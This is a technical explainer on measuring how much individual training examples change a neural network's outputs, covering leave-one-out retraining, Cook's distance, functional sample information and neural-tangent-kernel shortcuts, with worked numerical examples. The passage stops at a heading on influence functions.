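# Measuring how much each training example changes a neural network's outputs, and using the scores to summarise datasets

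## Removing one training example and comparing the networks

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape a machine-learning model's behaviour. Its oldest method is to remove one example from the data, fit the model again and see what changes. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces this method to work on linear regression in the 1970s and early 1980s, when statisticians wanted to know whether a single unusual measurement was pulling a fitted line away from the rest of the data.

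It is hard to tell how much each training example changes a neural network's outputs. A network can have millions of adjustable numbers, and its training set is often too large for anyone to read through. Some examples have wrong labels, many are near-duplicates, and a few are the only ones of their kind. In *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring an example by removing it, retraining the network, and measuring how far the outputs move on inputs outside the training set. They also found a way to estimate the score without retraining, and used it to discard part of a training set.

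### A network that tells fours from nines

In one test, Harutyunyan and colleagues used 1,000 images from MNIST to study the problem of telling handwritten fours from nines. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Heightman and Płodzień (2025) use it as the introductory exercise in *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics*. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 brightness values.

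A training example is an image together with its label, the answer somebody has given it. With only two classes, the label can be a single number, such as 1 for a nine and 0 for a four. The 1,000 labelled images form the training set.

The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies the brightness values by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats these steps to produce an output. Here the output is one number, which should be near 1 for nines and near 0 for fours. The simplest network in the 2021 experiments had one intermediate layer of 1,024 units, which required 784 × 1,024, or about 800,000, weights between the pixels and that layer.

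At the start, the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Training improves the outputs by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong they are. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes for high-school students, uses the squared error, which is the squared difference between the output and the label, averaged over the training set. An output of 0.7 for a nine is off by 0.3, so its squared error is 0.09. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times, usually computing the gradient from a small random batch of examples to save time.

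A network can have a low loss on its training images and still fail on new ones, because it can fit the quirks of its training set. People therefore hold some labelled images back. Textbooks often split these into a validation set, for adjusting the settings, and a test set, for one final check. Heightman and Płodzień give the example of using 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. When the task is to compare two networks, the validation set simply serves as a common set of inputs on which to run both.

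### Four things to compare

Leave-one-out removal trains the network twice, once on all 1,000 images and once on 999, leaving out, for example, a nine with an open loop that looks rather like a four. The architecture, starting weights and number of steps stay the same, so the differences between the two networks come from the missing image. One could measure several of these differences, and they are not equivalent.

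The most direct way to compare the two networks is to compare their weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd list the change in weights as one of several perspectives on influence, and say it is most useful for models such as linear regression, where each weight has a readable meaning. Few weights in a neural network have one. Comparing weights would also count a big change in a weight that hardly affects the output as much as an equal change in a weight that every prediction depends on. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore distinguish the information in the weights from the information the network uses in its predictions, and define a score for each.

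Most papers instead measure the change in loss on a single test input. The sign of the change shows whether the training example helped with that input (the loss rises when the example is removed) or hurt (the loss falls). This measure requires the test input's label.

Self-influence is the effect that training on an example has on the network's output for that same example. Feldman and Zhang (2020) call it memorisation in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, and define it as the drop in the probability that a network predicts an example's label when that example is removed from the training set. The value is near 0 if the other nines are enough for the network to classify the open-looped nine correctly. It is close to 1 for an ordinary four mislabelled "nine", because a network will output "nine" for that image only after training on it. Self-influence doesn't use held-out images, so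 it alone doesn't show whether the example affects the network's outputs for other images.

The output change is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the validation set. Harutyunyan and colleagues use information theory to derive a score that equals the output change up to a constant factor. Computing the output change requires the validation images but not their labels, because it only compares the two networks' outputs with each other.

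Some invented figures make the contrast with the loss plain. Suppose the validation set has three images:

| Validation image | Label | Output, trained with the example | Output, trained without it | Rise in squared error after removal | Squared difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nine | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.08 | 0.04 |
| A four | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Another nine | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
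| Average | | | | 0 | 0.04 |

Removal shifts the output by 0.2 on every image. The error rises on the first image, falls on the second, and stays the same on the third, because 0.9 and 1.1 are equally far from the target. The average loss alone would suggest that the example had no effect. The output change captures the shift but has no sign, so 0.04 alone doesn't show whether the network was better with the example or without it.

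Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) treat these output-based measures as one family in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, a paper mainly about how much a model's predictions reveal about private training data. For each measure, one trains a model with and without a point, queries both versions on chosen inputs, and computes a distance between the two sets of results. Querying the removed point gives self-influence, while querying a test input and recording the loss gives influence in the usual sense. This helps show how the measures are connected, but they can still rank the same examples differently, as the invented figures suggest, so a good result for self-influence may not hold for output change.

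### The price of doing it directly

Scoring every example by retraining takes n + 1 training runs for n examples, one on the full dataset and one with each example left out. For 1,000 small images, that is 1,001 runs, which is tedious but possible. Harutyunyan and colleagues retrained without each example in turn to check their estimates. The whole MNIST training set would take 60,001 runs. The runs can go in parallel, and anyone who stores the resulting networks can query them again later with little computation, but this doesn't help much when a single run already takes a lot of computation.

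Randomness multiplies the number of training runs needed. Training starts from random weights and takes its batches in random order, so two runs on identical data generally end in different networks. This variation can easily hide the small effect of removing one example among thousands. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) write in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", meaning that the effect exists but takes many runs to detect. According to Feldman and Zhang, estimating self-influence for 50,000 examples with a standard deviation below 0.1, on a scale where the largest possible drop is 1, would take millions of runs.

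Researchers can reduce the noise by giving both runs the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. *LoRIF* (2026) used this method on GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by present standards. The runs with and without an example shared their starting weights and batches, except that the batch containing the removed example shrank from eight items to seven. The experimenters still averaged over 50 seeds. Removing just 50 of the 1,024 training sequences, one at a time, took 2,550 training runs, and doing the same for all 1,024 would have taken 51,250.

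Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the finished network's weights. Rohit and Laird (2024) note in *Importance of training data points* that, for neural networks, the two procedures are not guaranteed to agree.

Researchers are therefore interested in estimates that skip the retraining. Ye and colleagues spent 100 hours of graphics-processor time training 4,500 small networks for one comparison, but only 40 minutes on a formula that approximates the same quantities. However, in *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found that with several popular estimation methods, an example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores to decide which data to delete.

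### What people want from the scores

One of the main uses of these scores is choosing which data to delete. If removing an example barely changes the outputs, the example is probably redundant because others in the training set have the same effect. Removing enough of these examples leaves a smaller training set that gives nearly the same performance, which is the aim of dataset summarisation. Among the examples whose removal changes the outputs most, people hope to find wrong labels to correct and rare but informative cases, so that they can collect more like them.

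These last two aims conflict, because removing either a mislabelled example or a rare one can change the network's outputs a lot. This happens for much the same reason in both cases: nothing else in the training set would have led the network to the same answer. When Harutyunyan and colleagues planted wrong labels in their data, the mislabelled examples scored much higher on average than the correct ones. Feldman and Zhang looked through the images with high self-influence and found a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and labelling mistakes.

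A training example can change a model a lot without improving it. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate this with regression. Most of their points lie along the line y = 2x, and one stray point sits far below it, at x = 5, y = 1.2. A least-squares line fitted to all the points fits badly everywhere, but one fitted without the stray point fits well. The stray point is the most influential in the dataset by any measure of change, yet removing it improves the model. Harutyunyan and colleagues call high-scoring examples "informative", which should be read as saying that these examples change the network a lot, whether or not they improve it.

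Low scores can also mislead. If the training set contains two identical copies of an image, removing either one leaves the other, so both score close to zero. Yet removing both may deprive the network of something that no other image supplies. *Integrated Influence* (2025) argues more generally that leave-one-out removal takes away only what is unique to an example, while whatever the example shares with others stays in the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this point to distinguish influence analysis from the selection of small training sets. Influence analysis mostly identifies necessary examples, those whose removal would reduce performance even with all the others present. Shrinking a dataset requires a sufficient set, one that can stand in for the whole. A score designed to identify necessary examples may not be good at finding a sufficient set, and only experiments can settle whether it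 is.

### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical derivation can establish exactly what a score equals for a simplified network, but not how closely a real network resembles the simplified one, so researchers also compare the estimates with actual retraining. The effect of removing a single example is so noisy that many of them remove large groups instead. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes tests that train networks on 50 random halves of the training set and check whether the scores predict the networks' outputs. Passing such a test is good evidence that the scores are accurate for groups, but weaker evidence that they are accurate for any one example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defends the average effect of removing one example as a principled standard, but warns that a stable estimate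 may need an extremely large number of training runs.

Neither approach shows what kind of example scores high. Sorting an ordinary dataset by score and looking at both ends helps, but there are no known answers to check against, so it is easy to see a pattern one expects. Experimenters can get known answers by corrupting some labels on purpose, then counting how often a corrupted example outscores a clean one. A score can do well on this test and still rank the clean examples poorly, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) cautions that tests tied to one application, such as finding bad labels or selecting data, give only a partial picture of a score's quality.

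Pruning experiments come closest to practical use. Researchers delete the lowest-scoring examples, retrain the network, and measure its accuracy on held-out data. They need to compare the result with deleting the same number of examples at random, since random deletion can reduce accuracy surprisingly little. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Feldman and Zhang found that removing a random 32% of the training images lowered accuracy by only about 2.6 percentage points.

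## Defining the score: from information to average output change

Cook's distance, proposed in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977), is a precursor of the output change. It measures how much each data point contributes to a fitted linear regression by comparing the fits with and without that point. Leave-one-out removal makes the same comparison for networks, but linear regression is simple enough to work out by hand.

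### Cook's distance

Fit a regression to n data points, delete point i, fit it again, and compare the two sets of predictions on all n points. Cook's distance is

Dᵢ = Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ỹⱼ)² / (p s²)

where ŷⱼ is the prediction for point j from the full fit, ỹⱼ is the prediction from the fit without point i, and p is the number of weights. The last quantity, s², estimates the noise in the labels: it is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − p, and a residual is the difference between a prediction and the label. The denominator is the same for every point, so the ranking depends only on the summed squared changes in the predictions.

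For linear regression nobody has to do the second fit. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) gives the weights after a deletion in terms of two numbers from the original fit, the point's residual eᵢ and its leverage hᵢ. Putting that result into Cook's formula gives

Dᵢ = (eᵢ² / (p s²)) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a point can pull the fit towards itself because of its position among the inputs. It doesn't depend on the labels. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a point's leverage in a regression with an intercept is 1/n plus a term that grows with the point's squared distance from the centre of the inputs.

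A small regression shows the effect of both factors. Take the model f(x) = wx, a line through the origin with one weight, and three training points written as (input, label), where A is (1, 1), B is (1, 1) and C is (2, 4). Least squares sets w to Σxy / Σx², which is 10/6, or about 1.667. The line is 0.667 too high at A and B and 0.667 too low at C, so all three residuals are equal in size. The leverage of a point in this model is x² / Σx², which is 1/6 for A and B and 2/3 for C. Removing A moves w from 1.667 to 1.8, while removing C moves it to 1. Cook's distance is 0.16 for A and 4 for C.

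The factor (1 − hᵢ)² is there because a high-leverage point pulls the fitted line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. The full fit misses C by only 0.667, but a line fitted without C misses it by 2.

Cook's distance can also be written as the distance between the weights before and after an example is deleted. *Influence Sketching* (2016) measures this distance relative to the weights' covariance, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how those uncertainties are correlated. The weight-based and output-based descriptions give the same number in linear regression but generally not in a neural network, which is why Harutyunyan and colleagues define separate scores for weights and outputs.

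### Scoring an example before anyone has labelled it

The idea of averaging output changes over a set of inputs also turned up in active learning, where the aim is to choose which unlabelled examples are worth paying somebody to label. Freytag, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Selecting Influential Examples*, called their score the expected model output change. They add a candidate x′ to the training set instead of removing one, and compute

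Δf(x′) = average over possible labels y′ of [ average over inputs x of |f(x) − f′(x)| ]

where f is the current model and f′ is the model after training on x′ with label y′ as well. Since the label is unknown, each possible label counts in proportion to the probability that the current model gives it. Suppose the model gives an unlabelled digit a 60% chance of being a nine and 40% of being a four, and that adding it as a nine would shift the outputs by 0.01 on average and adding it as a four by 0.05. The score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.026.

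Earlier work in active learning had looked for examples that would change the model's weights the most. Freytag and colleagues objected that this doesn't account for where the data lie, because a big change in the weights may affect only inputs that hardly ever occur. They also argued that output change should matter for accuracy. Let g be the best model one could learn from all possible data. By the triangle inequality, the distance from f to g is at most the distance from f to f′ plus the distance from f′ to g. Adding an example therefore can't bring the model closer to g by more than the output change it causes. An example that changes no outputs can't help, but one that changes many could help or do harm, and Freytag and colleagues say that a high score guarantees nothing.

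This carries over to the squared differences used by Harutyunyan and colleagues if we take their root mean square, which obeys the triangle inequality even though squared differences alone don't. Removing one example therefore can't change the root-mean-square error on the validation set by more than the square root of the output change, whatever the validation labels are. This is a fairly strong reason to trust low scores, but only when a single example is removed.

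The choice between absolute and squared differences can change how training examples rank. Suppose there are ten validation inputs, and one training example shifts a single output by 1 while another shifts all ten by 0.2. The second example has the larger average absolute difference (0.2 against 0.1), but the first has the larger average squared difference (0.1 against 0.04), because squaring favours examples with a large effect on a few inputs.

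Käding, Rodner and colleagues (2016) extended the expected output change to deep networks in *Active and Continuous Exploration with Deep Neural Networks*. They described examples with a small value as redundant, because labelling them would probably not change the outputs. The remaining step was to apply the same reasoning to examples that already have labels, in order to discard some of them.

### From information to squared differences

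Harutyunyan and colleagues started from the question of how much information a network's weights contain about one training example that the other examples don't provide, rather than from Cook's distance or active learning.

Information theory has a quantity for this, the conditional mutual information. Imagine somebody who knows the whole training set apart from example i, and who wants to guess the trained weights. Not knowing the missing example, they have to average over everything that might fill the gap, which gives a spread-out distribution r(w). Once they learn that the example is zᵢ, their distribution becomes p(w | S), the distribution of weights that training on the full set S produces. The unique information in zᵢ is the distance between these two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

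KL(p ‖ r) = average over w drawn from p of log( p(w) / r(w) )

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and grows as draws from p become easier to tell apart from draws from r.

The trouble is r(w). Computing it means training again and again with different replacements for the missing example, and then repeating the whole exercise for every other example. Harutyunyan and colleagues replace r with something simpler, the distribution of weights after training on the other n − 1 examples alone. They call the result the sample information, or SI:

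SI(zᵢ) = KL( p(w | S) ‖ p(w | S₋ᵢ) )

where S₋ᵢ is the training set without example i. This is leave-one-out removal in the language of information. Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *Laplace Sample Information*, offer a helpful reading of it: somebody looks at the trained weights and tries to work out whether the example was in the training set, and SI is the weight of evidence they can expect to find.

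The 2021 paper presents SI as an upper bound on the unique information. In its one numerical check, a linear regression on 80 points in two dimensions, the unique information of a chosen example was about 1.3 and the bound about 3.0, so the bound can be quite loose. The paper proves the bound only on average over the examples that could have filled the slot, and Harutyunyan (2023), repeating the derivation in the doctoral thesis *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, claims it only for that average. It can fail for a single example. If removing an example leaves the distribution of weights unchanged, SI is zero, but the unique information is still positive as long as some other example in its place would have changed the weights. A score of zero therefore doesn't quite mean that the weights hold no information about the example.

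A worse problem arises when the random seed is fixed. Training is then deterministic and returns a single set of weights, w with the example or w₋ᵢ without it, so each distribution puts all its probability on one point. If w and w₋ᵢ differ at all, the second distribution gives w zero probability, so the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite. The divergence therefore shows whether the two networks are identical but not how far apart they are.

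Other researchers had dealt with this by assuming a training algorithm that adds continuous random noise at every step. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a definition for networks trained in the ordinary way, so they instead imagine adding Gaussian noise to the final weights after training. Each point then becomes a bell-shaped cloud, and the two clouds overlap, so the divergence is finite.

For one weight the calculation is short. Let the clouds have centres w and w₋ᵢ and the same variance σ². At a point v, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

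[ (v − w₋ᵢ)² − (v − w)² ] / (2σ²)

Now average over v drawn from the first cloud. The second square averages to σ², because that is what variance means. The first averages to σ² + (w − w₋ᵢ)², because the draws are centred on w and not on w₋ᵢ. The two σ² terms cancel, leaving (w − w₋ᵢ)² / (2σ²). With many weights and a noise covariance V, the same steps give

SI = ½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ)

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the expression is a squared distance in which V determines how much each direction counts.

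Doing the same to the outputs gives the functional sample information, F-SI. Here the imagined noise, with variance σ², goes on the network's prediction for an input x, and the divergence between the noisy predictions is averaged over inputs:

F-SI = (1 / 2σ²) × average over x of ‖f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)‖²

where f and f₋ᵢ are the networks trained with and without the example, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference if the network has several outputs. That is the output change divided by 2σ². The average should run over the whole population of inputs, which nobody has, so a validation set stands in for it.

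The user chooses the value of σ. Choosing 0.1 instead of 1 makes every score 100 times larger but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the absolute amount of "information" in an example means little. Harutyunyan and colleagues set σ to 1. Somebody who only wants to rank examples could drop the information theory and use the mean squared output change.

Equation 16 of the 2021 paper, the version of the score for a validation set, is missing a square, and the thesis repeats the misprint. The difference between the outputs should be squared, as it is in Equation 8, which gives the score for a deterministic training algorithm. The line after Equation 16 rewrites the same quantity as a squared distance between weights, which would be false without the square.

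### How the two scores are related

For a small change in the weights, the change in an output is roughly the gradient of that output multiplied by the change in the weights. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

F-SI ≈ (1 / 2σ²) (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ F (w − w₋ᵢ)

where F is the average over inputs of the output gradient times its own transpose. This is the Fisher information matrix for outputs with Gaussian noise, and it records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of change in the weights. Set beside the formula for SI, the two match if V⁻¹ = F, taking σ as 1. So F-SI is SI with a particular choice of smoothing noise, the inverse of the Fisher matrix: a lot of noise on weights that the predictions hardly use and very little on those they depend on. For a linearised network, which replaces the real one by its first-order approximation around the starting weights, the match is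 exact.

F may not have an inverse. When a network with 800,000 weights and one output is compared on 1,000 validation images, its weights can move in a great many directions without changing any validation output. F is zero in those directions, so it can't be inverted, and the noise there would have to be infinite. F-SI is still well defined and ignores those directions, whereas SI with ordinary noise would count them.

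Harutyunyan and colleagues give a second natural choice for V. Training on small random batches keeps the weights jittering around the minimum of the loss, and V can be the covariance of this jitter. The SI then needs no invented noise, provided that removing an example leaves the jitter about the same. If the jitter comes from equal, independent noise in every weight's gradient, the formula reduces to Cook's distance up to a constant. In the three-point regression, taking V as the usual estimated variance of w gives an SI of 0.08 for A and 2 for C, half their Cook's distances.

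F-SI differs from Cook's distance mostly in the choice of inputs. Cook's distance sums the squared changes in prediction over the training points, while F-SI averages them over a validation set. If the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, the two measures will rank the training examples similarly. If the validation set contains mostly nines with open loops, the training examples that teach the network about open loops will rank higher under F-SI.

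Both scores miss an example's effect on how certain the fit is. In linear regression, an example that the rest of the data already predicts perfectly has a residual of zero, so removing it changes neither the weights nor the outputs, even though it may have made the fit more certain. Kaiser and colleagues capture this effect by giving each of the two networks its own distribution over weights, with a width based on the curvature of the loss around that network's weights. Their score therefore stays above zero when removal changes only the width.

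### Self-influence, memorisation and distinguishability

F-SI measures an example's effect on other inputs. Several better-known scores measure its effect on itself, and the names are easy to confuse.

The memorisation score, which Feldman and Zhang used, compares two probabilities over the randomness of training:

mem(i) = Pr[ a network trained on S predicts yᵢ for xᵢ ] − Pr[ a network trained on S₋ᵢ predicts yᵢ for xᵢ ]

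*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes this as a form of self-influence and contrasts it with cross-influence, the effect of example i on the prediction for another example j. F-SI is closer to an average of squared cross-influences, where each j is a validation input.

Other authors define self-influence through the loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines it as a training example's contribution to its own loss. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) gives the usual estimate, gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature) of the training loss.

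Output change and self-influence are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Removing an example shifts the weights by an amount roughly proportional to H⁻¹g, so the output change is roughly proportional to gᵀH⁻¹FH⁻¹g. With a squared-error loss and validation inputs distributed like the training inputs, F is nearly proportional to H, which makes the output change roughly proportional to the self-influence, gᵀH⁻¹g. The two scores should then rank examples similarly, at least where the leverages are small.

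Self-influence and F-SI differ when an example concerns something that the validation set doesn't contain. Suppose the three-point regression has a second input u, with its own weight v that starts at 0, and we add a training point D with x = 0, u = 1 and label 3. Every other input, in training or validation, has u = 0. Training with D sets v to 3, and training without it leaves v at 0. Removing D therefore lowers the prediction for D from 3 to 0, which is a large self-influence, but changes no validation output, so F-SI is zero. That zero doesn't show whether D is junk or a rare case that the validation set happens to lack.

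Leave-one-out distinguishability, from Ye and colleagues, covers both situations, since the query can be the removed example or any other input. Let f_S(Q) be the distribution of a network's predictions on a set of query inputs Q, over the randomness of training on S. Then

LOOD(Q; S, S₋ᵢ) = dist( f_S(Q), f_S₋ᵢ(Q) )

where dist is any distance between distributions. The authors mostly use the KL divergence. Querying each validation input separately, adding Gaussian noise to deterministic predictions and averaging the KL divergences gives F-SI.

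Ye and colleagues also examined which query gives the largest distance, using Gaussian processes, a type of model that very wide networks resemble. In their experiments on images, it was the removed example itself. When this holds, self-influence measures an example's largest effect, and F-SI measures its average effect over the validation set. This result depends on the inputs being scaled alike. In the regression above, removing A shifts the output by 0.267 at x = 2 but by only 0.133 at A's own input, x = 1.

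Comparing whole distributions of outputs matters when training is random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression task in which removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution barely moved the average output but made the outputs vary far more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the average. F-SI with a fixed seed can't detect a change in variation between runs because it compares a single pair of networks. Giving the two networks different seeds doesn't help, because the squared difference then includes the ordinary variation between runs, and even an example with no effect gets a positive score.

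"Functional self-influence" doesn't seem to be an established term. Harutyunyan and colleagues write "functional sample information", and the confusion probably comes from their abbreviation, F-SI, since "SI" often stands for self-influence elsewhere. Taken literally, "functional self-influence" would mean the output change at the example itself, which is how Ye and colleagues use "self-influence". F-SI is the output change across a validation set. The distinction is not always clear. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) starts from an example's influence on a validation set, drops a term that it treats as close to zero, and arrives at a score with the form of self-influence, gᵀH⁻¹g, but with the curvature of the validation loss in place of H.

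### The score worked out for three points

In the earlier example, f(x) = wx and the training examples are A (1, 1), B (1, 1) and C (2, 4). Suppose the validation inputs are 1 and 2, and σ is 1. If removing an example changes the weight by d, the two outputs change by d and 2d. The mean squared output change is therefore (d² + 4d²) / 2 = 2.5d², and F-SI is half of that, or 1.25d².

| Labels | Removed | w before | w after | Output change | F-SI |
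|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 1.667 | 1.8 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Original | C | 1.667 | 1 | 1.111 | 0.556 |
| Original | A and B | 1.667 | 2 | 0.278 | 0.139 |
| A relabelled −1 | A | 1.333 | 1.8 | 0.544 | 0.272 |
| A relabelled −1 | B | 1.333 | 1.4 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| A relabelled −1 | C | 1.333 | 0 | 4.444 | 2.222 |

With the original labels, C scores 25 times as high as A, although the line misses both by the same distance and a ranking by error would tie them. The whole difference comes from leverage. C is further out, where a given error changes the slope more, and there is no similar point to hold the line in place when C is removed. With the unsquared formula of equation 16, the ratio would be 5.

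The scores of A and B add up to 0.044, but removing both gives 0.139, about three times as much. Part of the gap comes from squaring. Two equal shifts in the same direction make a shift twice as large, and its square is four times as large, which would already give 0.089. The rest comes from redundancy. Without A, only B holds the line down, so B's score rises from 0.022 to 0.05. Adding scores can also overestimate the effect. Removing A and C together gives 0.556, slightly less than the sum of their separate scores, because the two pull the line in opposite directions. Single-example scores are therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of removing many examples at once, and scores for whole subsets need separate treatment.

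If A is given the wrong label, −1 instead of 1, its score rises from 0.022 to 0.272, as a score meant to expose bad labels should. But C's score also rises, from 0.556 to 2.222, although its label is unchanged. The wrong label on A makes C more important. Without C, the line is fitted only to A and B, whose labels now contradict each other at the same input, so it becomes flat (w = 0). Someone checking labels from the highest score down would look at C first and find nothing wrong with it. The plain residuals work better in this case because they rank A above C, at 2.33 and 1.33.

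Suppose the correct labels for the validation inputs are 1 and 4, consistent with the original training data. With the bad label in place, the mean squared error on the validation set is 0.94. Deleting A, which has the second-highest score, lowers the error to 0.4, while deleting C, which has the highest, raises it to 8.5.

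## Computing the score without retraining

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid the 1,001 training runs by replacing the network with a simpler one whose training they can solve analytically. They can then use matrix algebra to calculate the effect of deleting an example. Influence functions, Gaussian processes and the memory-perturbation equation also avoid retraining, but each makes a different approximation.

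### A network with a known training path

The simpler network is the linearised one:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)ᵀ (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the starting weights, f₀(x) is the output they give, and ∇f₀(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The linearised network is still a complicated function of the image, but it is linear in the weights, so training it with squared error is ordinary linear regression with ∇f₀(x) as the input. The approximation holds as long as training doesn't move the weights far. It therefore works better for very wide networks and for pretrained ones, which have already learned from another dataset and start close to where they will finish.

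The next step is to build the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written Θ. For a network with one output and n training examples, Θ is an n × n matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the inner product of their gradients, ∇f₀(xᵢ)ᵀ∇f₀(xⱼ). It gives the rate at which an error on example j moves the output for example i. Two similar images of the digit nine have a large entry, because a weight change that corrects one also corrects the other.

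Storing every gradient for 1,000 examples and a network with 10 million weights takes enough memory for 10 billion numbers. Harutyunyan and colleagues pick 2,000 weights at random from each layer and compute the inner products from those alone, which leaves about 10,000 weights for a typical network. They sample each layer separately because gradients can be much larger in some layers than in others. A layer's full contribution can be estimated by multiplying its sampled sum by the number of weights in the layer divided by 2,000.

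Now the training itself. A small gradient step changes the training outputs at a rate of −ηΘ(f(X) − Y), where η is the learning rate, f(X) is the list of outputs for all the training examples and Y is the list of labels. In a real network Θ changes as the weights move. In the linearised network it stays fixed, so this is a linear differential equation with a known solution. After training for time t, the output for any input x is

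f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηtΘ)) (Y − f₀(X))

where Θ(x, X) is the row of inner products between the gradient at x and those of the training examples. The weights are

w_t = w₀ + ∇f₀(X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηtΘ)) (Y − f₀(X))

Equation 10 of the 2021 paper, which gives the weights, leaves out w₀ and ends with f₀(X) − Y, the opposite sign to equation 11 for the outputs. As printed, it would move the outputs away from the labels. Harutyunyan's thesis repeats the error, but the derivation in the paper's appendix agrees with the version above.

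The eigenvectors of Θ are patterns of error across the training set that shrink independently, each by a factor of e^(−ημt), where μ is its eigenvalue. Patterns that many examples share usually have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them early. For gradient descent in separate steps, the thesis replaces e^(−ηtΘ) with (I − ηΘ)^t. A penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting weights changes Θ to Θ + λI in the inverse and the exponential.

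Everything on the right-hand side is available before training starts: the starting outputs, the starting gradients, the labels, the learning rate and the stopping time. The formula therefore gives the trained network's outputs without a single training step. (A pretrained network has of course had a training run already, but on other data.)

### Deleting an example

Deleting example i removes its row and column from Θ and its label from Y. Inverting the smaller matrix from scratch would waste most of the work already done on the larger one. Write P for Θ⁻¹. For a network with one output,

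(Θ₋ᵢ)⁻¹ = P₋ᵢ − pᵢpᵢᵀ / Pᵢᵢ

where P₋ᵢ is P without row i and column i, pᵢ is column i without its own entry, and Pᵢᵢ is that entry. This takes about n² operations, against n³ for a fresh inverse. If training stops before convergence, the exponential changes too, and Harutyunyan and colleagues handle it by updating the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Θ, also in about n² operations. The last step is to compute both sets of validation outputs and take the output change.

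The three-point regression from the previous section shows the whole calculation. Since f(x) = wx is already linear in w, the formula is exact here. The gradient of the output is x, so each kernel entry is a product of two inputs, and the only nonzero eigenvalue is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. (This Θ has no inverse, but the product Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−ηtΘ)) still has a finite limit.) Starting from w = 0,

- with all three points, w_t = (1 − e^(−6ηt)) × 10/6
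- without A, w_t = (1 − e^(−5ηt)) × 9/5
- without C, w_t = 1 − e^(−2ηt)

At convergence, removing A raises the weight from 1.667 to 1.8, as before. At ηt = 0.1, removing A lowers the weight from 0.752 to 0.708, because one fewer point is pulling the line up from zero. The effect changes sign near ηt = 0.28, so stopping there would give A a score of almost zero. The score therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the example. For the fours and nines, the 2021 experiments used 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

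At convergence there is also a shortcut that shows where high scores come from. Fit the network without example i, then put the example back with whatever label this fit already predicts for it. Nothing moves, because the new point has no error. Now change its label to the real one, yᵢ. The outputs depend linearly on the labels, so

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = cᵢ(x) × (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

where cᵢ(x) is entry i of Θ(x, X)(Θ + λI)⁻¹, the amount by which the output at x rises when label i rises by 1. An example scores high when the rest of the data predict its label badly and its label also has a strong effect on the validation outputs. For C, the fit without it misses by 4 − 2 = 2 and cᵢ(x) is x/3, so the outputs at 1 and 2 shift by 0.667 and 1.333, which gives the output change of 1.111 found earlier.

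### Why the exact method stays small

For n training examples, m validation inputs, k outputs and d₀ sampled weights, Harutyunyan and colleagues put the cost of scoring every example at the order of

C + nmk²d₀ + n²mk² + n³k²

where C is the cost of one pass over the training data. The size of the network matters only through C, which is why the method copes with large networks. The size of the dataset matters much more. Each deletion updates a matrix with n² entries, and there are n deletions, so the last term grows with the cube of n. With several outputs it is slightly worse than the formula suggests. Deleting one example removes k rows instead of one, and the paper's appendix accordingly gives n²k³ per deletion, not n²k².

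With 1,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and one output, n³ is a billion, and computing the kernel entries takes longer than all the deletions. For all 60,000 MNIST training images, n³ is 216,000 times larger. The kernel grows from a million numbers to 3.6 billion, which take up about 14 gigabytes at four bytes each. With ten outputs, one per digit, the kernel would need 1.4 terabytes.

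Sampling 10,000 coordinates also limits the kernel's rank to 10,000, so the kernel has no inverse when nk exceeds 10,000 unless λ is positive. Most of the 2021 experiments used 1,000 examples, and the largest used 8,200. The method is convenient at that size, and it was about 30 times faster than influence functions when the two were compared.

### Influence functions

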